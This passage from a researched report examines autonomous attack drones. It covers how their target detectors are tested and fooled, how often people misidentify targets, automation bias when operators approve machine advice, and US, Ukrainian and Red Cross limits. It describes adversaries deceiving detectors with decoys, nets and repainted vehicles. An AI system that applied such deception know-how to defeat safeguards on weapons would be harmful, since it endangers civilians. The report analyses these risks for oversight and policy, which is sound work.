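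One campaign can still be worth a lot if it separates good weapons from bad ones. Suppose a red team would succeed in fooling 90 per cent of unreliable weapons but only 10 per cent of reliable ones. If it fails, the odds that the weapon is unreliable shrink by a factor of

(1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1/9.

A second type of red team also fools 90 per cent of unreliable weapons, but it fools 85 per cent of reliable ones too. Each time it fails to fool a weapon, the odds that the weapon is unreliable are multiplied by only 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or 2/3. Five independent failures reduce those odds to 13 per cent of their starting value, while a single failure by the first team reduces them to 11 per cent. A red team's success rate against unreliable weapons therefore doesn't show how strongly its failure would count as evidence of reliability. To find out, testers have to try the team on weapons they already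 know to be unreliable and on others they know to be reliable. With autonomous targeting, it is hard to see where the reliable ones would come from.

A failed campaign also covers only the tricks the team had the time and materials to try. An enemy who captures a drone and studies its detector for months may find others.

### New versions and shared flaws

Developers respond to a new trick by retraining the detector, which can then make errors it did not make before. In Shaya's simulated library with gaps, adding images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle made the networks worse at recognising the other ten. Accuracy on those ten dropped from 41 to 29 per cent when their nearest images were 30 degrees from that angle, but by only about two points when they were 15 degrees away.

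An army that retrains its detector every two weeks would need about 214 independent, error-free trials a day to support a claim of a 0.1 per cent error rate for every version. Rerunning the old test takes less work and can reveal abilities the detector has lost. But if developers keep correcting the errors it exposes, they gradually fit the detector to that test. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep separate test sets under controlled access.

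Copies of the same detector also share its flaws. Suppose 1,000 drones fly in an operation, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrongful strike. If the errors are unrelated, operations would average one wrongful strike each, and fewer than one operation in 1,000 would have more than five. If instead all the errors come from a single situation, such as a district where the school buses are painted green, the same average could come from 999 operations without an error and one in which every drone strikes a bus, so a long record without errors is weak evidence against a flaw of this kind.

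The Pentagon plans to field more than 200,000 AI-enabled attack drones by 2027. Several companies will make them, so they may not all use the same detector, and for many of them a person may still choose the target. But if all the drones selected their own targets, even a 0.1 per cent error rate would mean 200 wrongful strikes.

During the Iraq war in 2003, an American Patriot air defence system mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile, and its crew shot the plane down, killing both men aboard. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a British inquiry blamed several factors, including the way the system classified targets, the rules for firing and the autonomous operation of the batteries. If such a classification rule is built into the software, correcting it in one battery leaves it unchanged in all the others.

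### Test programmes in 2025 and 2026

Recent American programmes test drones in much harder conditions than an open field. The Drone Dominance Program is a $1.1 billion competition for cheap attack drones. The tender for its second phase, S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), describes an event called Gauntlet II, planned for late summer 2026, where soldiers would fly the drones in largely unscripted missions. The missions involve moving and stationary targets, jamming, bad weather and darkness, and some take place inside buildings, trenches and tunnels. The tender's list of mission conditions does not mention decoys or civilians.

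The number of flights is also small for measuring rare errors. Each company had to bring at least 20 drones to the qualifying event and deliver 120 for training and testing before Gauntlet II. Twenty error-free flights would support a claim that the error rate is at most 14 per cent, and 120 would lower that limit to 2.5 per cent.

The competition measures how well soldiers and drones perform together. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* says that automatic target recognition gives companies an advantage but is not required. In other soldier trials, described in DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026), the military required a human in the loop for Anduril's Bolt-M strike drone. If a person chooses the target, a hit does not show that the software would have chosen it. Lafontaine's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with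 small UAS* (2025) presents the recognition aids that the US Army is developing for small drones as a way for squads to detect targets faster.

The closest published test of the choice itself took place in simulation. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested a quadcopter that had to search for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and mark it. The 215 scenarios differed in the direction of approach, the concealment of the targets, and the number and proximity of civilians.

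The drone classified both military and civilian objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had bystanders nearby, even in the easier scenarios, and the team concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. Its recognition software was good enough to identify the bystanders. The weakness was in how the drone used that information, which a test of recognition alone would have missed.

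REBAR gives each run a pass rate and a difficulty score, which is based on the easiest task that the drone passed. In the team's worked example, a drone passes tasks of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 in one run and scores 30. In the next run it fails the easiest task but passes the other two, so its difficulty score rises to 50 while its pass rate falls from 100 to 66 per cent. A buyer who saw only the difficulty scores would think that the second run had gone better.

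The scenarios include no decoys, and the team acknowledges that simulation can't measure how well a drone withstands an adversary's physical tampering. If the 215 scenarios had been fully independent and the drone had passed each one once, the result would have supported an error rate of at most 1.4 per cent under those simulated conditions.

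## Do people judge better, and does human approval fix the problem?

Without autonomous targeting, soldiers and pilots choose the targets, and they make mistakes too. Supporters of autonomous weapons therefore argue that the software only has to be better than the people it replaces. A common compromise is for software to propose targets and a person to approve them. Both the argument and the compromise depend on how well people judge targets, alone and with a machine's advice.

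### A weapon with nothing to fear

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known version of the argument in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. A soldier who isn't sure whether a figure is armed may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. Designers can make a robot wait for clearer evidence because it has no life to protect. It also doesn't tire, panic or take revenge.

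The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 supports Arkin's argument. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the plane down.

His point about self-defence is weaker for drones. A pilot several kilometres away is in no danger from the person on his screen, so he can already wait, and a drone that destroys itself can wait only as long as its battery lasts. Removing the pilot also doesn't remove emotion entirely, because people choose the threshold and the target list before launch, and a frightened or angry commander can set the threshold too low for a thousand drones at once.

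The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised objections that would remain even if autonomous weapons made fewer errors. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a death caused by an autonomous weapon's own choice. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he conceded that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged, but defended the intuition that sending a robot to kill people is deeply disrespectful to them.

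Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges objections that depend on the weapon not being human. One is that a decision to kill requires a combatant who can suffer psychologically and who risks sacrifice. Taken strictly, this objection would also count against a pilot who flies an armed drone from another continent, because that pilot risks little.

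If Sparrow is right about respect, no error rate is low enough to justify autonomous targeting. Otherwise, it matters a great deal how the system's errors compare with people's, and that comparison requires an error rate for people doing the same task.

### How often people get it wrong

CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In an area with daily attacks, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. After a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. A helicopter crew who thought they were preventing an attack aimed at a convoy carrying women and children. Troops also misidentify their own side. Friendly fire accounted for 17 per cent of US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003.

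In all three civilian cases, people had information that a detector would have lacked, and it misled them. Frequent attacks are a good reason to expect weapons, but people who expect a rifle may stop checking whether the object is a sickle.

CNA's figure is the share of casualties that came from misidentification, not the share of strikes in which it happened. It could be one half whether troops misidentified their target in one strike out of ten or one out of a thousand, so it does not give an error rate that software would have to beat. However, even software that never misidentified a target would not have prevented the other half of the casualties.

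CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021) draws on several thousand incidents and divides civilian harm into two types of misidentification and three of collateral damage. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study of American counterterrorism strikes, lists causes including failure to detect civilians, secondary explosions, and civilians entering the area after the weapon is released. An autonomous weapon can harm civilians in all of these ways too.

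Even the number of deaths is in dispute. Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian harm, counted at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the US-led coalition's actions, while the coalition admitted 1,437 casualties. Using the official number as the human baseline would set a standard nearly six times stricter than using Airwars' count.

### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike on a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul killed three men and seven children, all civilians. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans.

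General Kenneth McKenzie said in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) that his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. One recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six Reaper drones watched a compound that analysts linked to the group, and a white Corolla arrived there at 8.52 a.m.

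The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. The strike cell, the team directing the attack from Qatar, followed him for about eight hours and interpreted his actions as preparation for an attack. He received a computer bag at the suspect compound, and the airport bomber had used the same kind of bag, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Analysts later judged a package in his car to be explosives because of its size and how carefully he loaded it, according to investigation documents quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*. Airwars says he was loading water for aid distribution.

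After the missile hit, a large fireball seemed to confirm that the car had carried a bomb. Investigators thought the fireball most likely came from a propane tank behind the car. If nobody had looked further, the strike could have entered the records as a correctly identified car bomb, and developers could later have trained or tested software on that false label.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) concluded that execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, led to the civilian deaths. The investigators found no violation of law and recommended measures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how strike teams check for civilians.

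The strike cell also overlooked the children, having reported two adult men at the scene. According to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed in real time. Trees and a courtyard overhang limited the view, according to the declassified file quoted by Airwars, so people failed in the same kind of clutter that makes detectors fail.

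Software might have helped the humans notice the child. A detector can search every frame for people while the humans concentrate on a car, though leaves and roofs can hide people from both. Nobody has published a test of a detector on the Kabul footage.

A detector would not have helped with the car. It would have labelled it "car", which nobody doubted, but could not have determined why the driver was carrying bags. If commanders had sent an autonomous weapon instead, they would have had to describe the target. Their intelligence pointed to a white Corolla, so every other white Corolla in the search area would have matched the description.

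People could have used context that no detector had. The Corolla stopped at a compound that housed the office of Nutrition and Education International, an aid organisation. An analyst who learned this during the day could have interpreted the bags and the careful loading differently.

McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, but also said his forces had lacked the time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning what the people under observation normally did. They could not tell from eight hours of video, taken on one unusual day, that Ahmadi was following his normal routine. The drone crews could add context only through a text chat, so more observers didn't guarantee more independent judgements.

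Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that the lead investigator, Lieutenant General Sami Said, repeatedly warned against generalising from a strike made in such haste and danger, but argues that the case still raises serious questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme. Airwars found similar errors elsewhere. In Ramadi in 2015, a strike killed a child whom observers had mistaken for "an unknown heavy object", and a later review on a 62-inch television showed a person of smaller stature. In Raqqa in 2016, coalition forces watched a building for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people inside had weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians. Airwars selected these cases, so they cannot show how common such errors are, but they make it harder to treat Kabul as unique.

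### Following a machine that guesses

In Kabul the observers reinforced one another's mistake. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested what happens when a machine contradicts someone whose judgement was reasonably good (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024).

Participants in a simulated drone mission had to kill enemies and spare civilians at 12 places. For each place, they saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

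The robot's opinion was random, and it disagreed half of the time, whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not know this, but the robot had told them beforehand that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The team had also shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction from a drone strike.

| | In the laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
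| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed their decision on firing when it disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 54% | 41% |

After a disagreement, the online participants did worse than the 50 per cent they would have scored by guessing. This is because a robot that randomly contradicts someone who is right 65 per cent of the time is wrong in 65 per cent of those contradictions. The robot disagreed in only half the trials, so accuracy over the whole session fell by roughly half as much as it did after disagreements, about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

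Participants also became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot agreed with them, even though its answers were random and gave them no new information. An operator may likewise become more confident when a machine draws a box around an object he already suspects is a target.

A talking humanoid changed participants' minds 68 per cent of the time, and a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box changed them 65 per cent of the time. A drone's display therefore wouldn't need a human face to have this effect. Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. This gives civilians some protection, but not much, because most people still changed their minds.

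The experiment tested memory more than recognition. The final picture contained no clue to whether it had shown enemies earlier, so participants who doubted the robot could not check by looking more closely. Holbrook and colleagues say the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and recommend testing people with relevant expertise. Their results apply best to situations where a person glimpses evidence and must decide after it is gone.

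Deferring to a machine is sometimes reasonable. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time should usually accept the answer of an adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time. The participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves and saw no results that could have corrected that view. An operator is in a similar position when a good detector is used in unfamiliar scenery and its confidence stays high, as happened with the Air Force's experimental model.

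### Do soldiers do better?

Kahn and colleagues studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the same test that members of the public in nine countries had taken in 2022. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the 2022 test who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The team randomised whether the advice was right, and whether participants heard that the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

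In the easier rounds, where every identifying feature was at least partly visible, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as the public. After adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimated chance was 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. These rates are far below those in Holbrook's experiments. One plausible reason is that participants could compare the aircraft with a guide instead of relying on memory.

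Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets had volunteered, knew more about AI and took the test three years later than the public. They also got 77 per cent correct in practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice was equally accurate under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to accuracy in the experiment. A drone operator who hears that a detector passed its tests would need to know whether those tests included nets, decoys and civilian trucks.

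The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, and concludes that distrust was more common than overtrust. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easy rounds, five each, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice. That gives about 520 rounds with advice, almost the same as the 516 cases in the analysis. If agreements were included, many cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had been right from the start and had nothing to change.

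People's stated trust in machines may differ from how they act. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on moral decisions in military settings, many participants questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none reported following its advice blindly. Holbrook's participants might have said the same about themselves.

A more reliable detector does not necessarily make its supervisor more useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 200 correct boxes in a row has little reason to study the next one, and may not notice if it marks a tractor by mistake.

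### What approval can catch

A person who approves boxes can remove the software's false alarms, but not its misses, which never get a box.

How many false alarms a person removes depends on the time available and on what the false targets look like. The table below starts from the objects that the detector accepted on the third road in the earlier example. Suppose that an operator with time to look approves 95 per cent of the military vehicles, 10 per cent of the civilian ones and half the decoys. With only a glance, the operator approves 95, 60 and 95 per cent. (All these rates are invented.)

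| Approval | Military | Civilian | Decoys | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 18.8 | 40 | 14% |
| Time to look | 9.0 | 1.9 | 20 | 29% |
| A glance | 9.0 | 11.3 | 38 | 15% |

The careful operator spares nine in ten of the civilian vehicles that the software would have struck. That is a large benefit, even though most of the remaining strikes hit decoys. The hurried operator barely changes precision, yet the army could still report that a person had approved every strike.

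No published experiment has measured these approval rates for real clutter and decoys. The following table gives the likely outcomes, based on the Kabul case, the experiments and the limits of the cameras.

| Error | Good video and time to look | A glance at a marked box | Link lost after lock-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor under branches, marked as a truck | Usually caught from another angle | Often approved | Caught only if the pilot noticed before locking on |
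| Scrapped pickup with mannequins | Often caught, because the figures never move | Usually approved | Not caught after lock-on |
| Rigid replica gun under a net | Sometimes caught, if nobody ever tends it | Usually approved | Not caught after lock-on |
| Person half hidden beside the target | Sometimes caught, but missed in Kabul | Usually missed | Missed if they arrive after lock-on |
| Tracker slips from the vehicle to debris | Caught if there is time to correct it | Not caught if it happens after approval | Not caught |

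With a good video link, a person helps most by getting new evidence, such as by sending the drone round to the other side of a net, waiting to see whether a gunner moves, or asking another unit what is in the village. Looking at the same picture for longer helps less, as the eight hours of surveillance over Kabul show. The extra time also exposes the drone to enemy fire and drains its battery.

A person who only glances at the screen has almost no evidence beyond what the software has. The cadets had at most 10 seconds to compare clear shapes with a guide, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 278 metres in that time. An operator supervising several drones may have less time for each box, and a vehicle 13 pixels wide has few features to compare.

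Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance in a study of meal planning. But in both of the Holbrook experiments, participants had chosen an answer before the robot gave its own, and most of them changed it when the robot's answer differed. Asking operators to judge first is therefore unlikely to be enough unless they also have something to check the machine against. An army could test this by mixing known decoys and civilian vehicles into the boxes during exercises and counting how many its operators approve.

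If the link to the drone is lost, a person's approval covers only what they saw before locking on. One Ukrainian pilot described marking a car from 2 or 3 kilometres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone would take 72 to 108 seconds to reach the car, so the approval would be that old when it arrived, compared with 18 seconds if the pilot had marked the car from 500 metres.

An older approval is less of a problem when the scene changes slowly. UNIAN, reporting Ukraine's account of Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, says some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. A bomber parked on a military airfield will almost certainly still be a military target a minute after approval, but a truck on a village street may have children beside it by then.

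A working link doesn't guarantee control either. According to UNIAN, Ukraine's defence ministry says that the operator of the LITAVR drone controls only its speed in the last phase of flight, and that everything else is automatic. It is unclear from this description whether the operator can still call off the attack. If he can't, he may see sagging fabric that reveals a decoy, or a bystander walking into view, and only be able to slow the drone down.

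## What limits do governments, developers and the Red Cross set?

If an army cannot count on a person to catch the software's mistakes, it can still limit what the weapon may attack, where it searches and how long it stays active. It can also require a person's approval.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, place and duration, along with human supervision, but did not propose that a person approve each attack. The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, whose latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ukrainian defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine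 Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026). The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons, so these rules may be internal instructions.

| | Targets | Place and time | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross proposal | Objects that are military by nature, never people | Limited area and duration, for example only where there are no civilians | Supervision, with time to step in and switch the weapon off |
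| Directive 3000.09 | No class excluded | Whatever fits the commander's intentions | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Ukrainian ministry rules | No limit reported | No limit reported | A person verifies the target in the final stage |

### Limits on targets

A ban on autonomous attacks on people would mean that weapons no longer had to tell soldiers from civilians or recognise surrender, tasks for which there seems to be no published aerial test. No detector could then select a farmer with a hoe as a target, but the ban would not protect a farmer standing beside an army truck, or a driver who climbs out with his hands up.

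The restriction to objects that are military by nature fits what a camera can see. A tank qualifies, but a van carrying ammunition does not, because it is a military objective only through its use. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would not have qualified either. Army trucks are harder to classify because they may look just like farm trucks. A cautious designer would leave them off the target list, and the drones would then let most supply traffic pass.

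Limits on what autonomous weapons may target don't help against decoys, because an inflatable tank imitates the kind of object that the Red Cross would still let such a weapon attack.

When the 2023 version of the directive appeared, an official said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but a weapon that defends a base, ship or vehicle against incoming objects does not, provided that an operator supervises it and can stop it. Few civilian objects resemble an incoming rocket, but the exemption still carries some risk. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British jet.

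### Limits on place and time

Restricting the search to an area without civilians means that more of the objects the weapon finds there are real targets, so a larger share of its identifications are correct. It also keeps the explosion away from bystanders. Decoys remain a problem because the enemy will put them where it expects the weapons to search.

The weapon also has to determine its own position accurately. Suppose a square 5 kilometres on each side contains no civilians, and a drone without satellite navigation may be up to 1 kilometre off. To be sure of staying inside, it has to keep to a square 3 kilometres on each side, 36 per cent of the area. If it may be 2 kilometres off, only 4 per cent is left. Bad conditions can increase the error. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* gives the example of snow-covered ground causing errors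 in a model that had too little training on different weather.

A time limit deals with information that goes out of date. If civilian vehicles enter an empty area at random, on average once every 30 minutes, the chance that none has entered after t minutes is

e^(−t/30),

or 85 per cent after 5 minutes, 37 per cent after half an hour and 14 per cent after an hour. (The rate is invented.) A short limit therefore prevents many encounters with civilians, but it makes no difference to someone who walks up to the target in the last three seconds.

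Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A drone with no radio link can only break off. The directive sets no numerical limit on time or area, so a commander who intends a ten-hour search of a whole district could comply. It also doesn't apply to mines, which can wait for a target much longer than any drone.

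### Approval in words and in practice

In Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop" when the department makes critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

That is stricter than the directive, which requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement but does not require a person to approve each target. Britain's wording is "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Such phrases allow for a ship's crew who face forty missiles at once and have no time to approve each shot. They also make it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

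Ukrainian statements are more definite. The spokesperson for Brave1, the state's defence technology programme, said that a person authorises every attack, and the head of testing at The Fourth Law told NPR that humans select the target. These statements are consistent with what is known about most Ukrainian drones, which use lock-on guidance, but not with the autonomous tests in Crimea that Mykhailo Fedorov described, unless the ministry's rule has an exception for tests.

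An operator's approval can remove many of the software's false alarms if the operator has time and a good picture. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. The experiments support his concern but not so broad a conclusion, because the West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice when they could see the aircraft well and had a guide to check it against.

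### What the American directive asks of a weapon

Of the three sets of rules, only the directive deals explicitly with deception. It requires tests to give enough confidence that a weapon works in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure mentions decoys, jamming and unexpected battlefield situations.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. In the first review, they check that the design and the plan for its use account for risks to "non-targets", which would include bystanders. The list for the second review omits this check but requires tests that reflect the consequences of an unintended engagement, which includes unacceptable harm to bystanders as well as strikes on the wrong object.

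The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for reducing failures to "acceptable levels" and makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A team could therefore satisfy the wording with far fewer than the roughly 3,000 independent, error-free trials needed to support a claim of one error in 1,000.

A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. If the enemy paints stripes on its trucks and developers retrain the detector in response, both the countermeasures and the detector have changed. Officials could treat every such change as substantial, but the enemy may then repaint its trucks before the reviews are finished. If they don't, the detector may gradually become quite different from the one they approved.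 The directive requires developers to test changes so that critical safety features do not get worse, but it also calls for software that they can reprogram rapidly.

A weapon does not need the senior reviews if it counts as semi-autonomous, which means it is intended to attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A drone ordered to attack any army truck in the district would therefore be autonomous, while one ordered to attack a particular column might not be, even if software picked the truck.

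Under this distinction, an American lawyer might classify the Zaporizhzhia drone as semi-autonomous if its operators chose the propane tanks at one station and its software could attack nothing else, even though headlines called it fully autonomous. If it could attack any propane tank it found, it would be autonomous. The drone could have hit the same apartment building in either case.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders can't easily check how the review process works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it.

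### American changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for reliable, controllable systems and rigorous testing. No new text appears to have been published by early December, so it is not yet known whether the tests against decoys and other countermeasures will be kept.

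Some members of Congress want to protect them. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about any revision that shortens testing or limits the human judgement of commanders and operators. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would write requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. A House proposal would require the Pentagon to set or revise guidelines for software that only recommends targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

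Meanwhile, the military is preparing for more autonomy. A targeting manual read by Bloomberg News, which was approved in April without public disclosure, states that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the new command to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. The Army has orders to speed up fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. It isn't clear in either case whether the weapons would choose their own targets.

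In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gave a rare look at how the Pentagon applies its AI principles in practice. It surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

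The survey isn't evidence that anyone broke the directive, because ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the article doesn't identify any as an autonomous weapon. But the directive depends on monitoring to detect when a weapon meets conditions that its testers did not foresee. In a January speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

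### Developers who refuse

Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the Ukrainian drone software company Sine Engineering, told The Kyiv Independent that his company was not pursuing full autonomy. He compared the problem to self-driving cars, which he said Tesla had worked on for ten years with enormous resources without making a product that a person could be sure of. Drones have an easier task in one way, because an army can send them to an empty field, while a car has to cope with ordinary traffic. But drones also face an enemy that changes how it tries to deceive them every few weeks.

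Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has also refused, which led to a conflict with the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the company as stating that today's frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". This objection applies to current technology and leaves open what the company would accept later.

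The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with actions that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented and coercive. By the start of October an appeals court had upheld the company's blacklisting, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

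The government's argument in the June memorandum is mainly about who decides. Under the memorandum, no company should be able to block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on, and commanders remain accountable for how they use it. This is a serious point, since soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system during an operation, but it doesn't address the claim about reliability. "Any lawful use" is also a weak safeguard against error, because the law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate.

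The dispute has little direct bearing on the weapons used in Ukraine. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told NPR that the AI on his drones is very different from the kind that runs in data centres and powers Claude. Even if every AI laboratory refused as Anthropic did, a developer could still train a free detector on pictures of trucks and connect it to a drone's steering.

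### The argument that Ukraine cannot wait

Azhnyuk argues for going further. He told The Kyiv Independent that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's force of first-person-view drones "by a factor of 100", and told NPR that if Ukraine loses the war, "there's no way for us to argue about the ethics of AI".

His other argument, that human decisions take too long, is strongest for air defence. An interceptor has seconds to react to a manoeuvring attack drone, the target is a machine, and few civilians fly over a country at war. A person has plenty of time to decide whether to strike a parked truck. The obstacle in that case is jamming or a shortage of pilots, and lock-on guidance already helps with jamming.

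If the country's existence is at stake, destroying a real target is worth more, so under the earlier strike rule the weapon may accept more doubt. In the earlier example of a road with few military vehicles, 32 per cent of the objects the weapon accepted as targets were real ones. At that rate, a strike is worthwhile only if destroying a real target is worth more than twice the harm of hitting a civilian vehicle. A launcher about to fire on a city might meet that test, but an ordinary supply truck would not. The protocol's presumption of civilian status would still apply, since Ukraine has joined it.

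If the number of strikes rises a hundredfold and the error rate stays the same, there will be a hundred times as many wrongful strikes. Some will hit Ukrainian soldiers or civilians, since much of the fighting is on Ukrainian land.

For now, Ukraine may lose less by waiting than the argument implies. An officer in its Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could spot. Azhnyuk himself has said that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy are already feasible but that there is no sign of mass deployment. This doesn't settle whether to wait on flights where no pilot can see the target, because the alternative to imperfect software there is no strike.

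### Russia and the United Nations

Russia has said less and less about its military AI since 2022, Euromaidan Press reports. At the United Nations, Russian diplomats have long argued that existing law is sufficient. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and Russia was one of three that voted against it.

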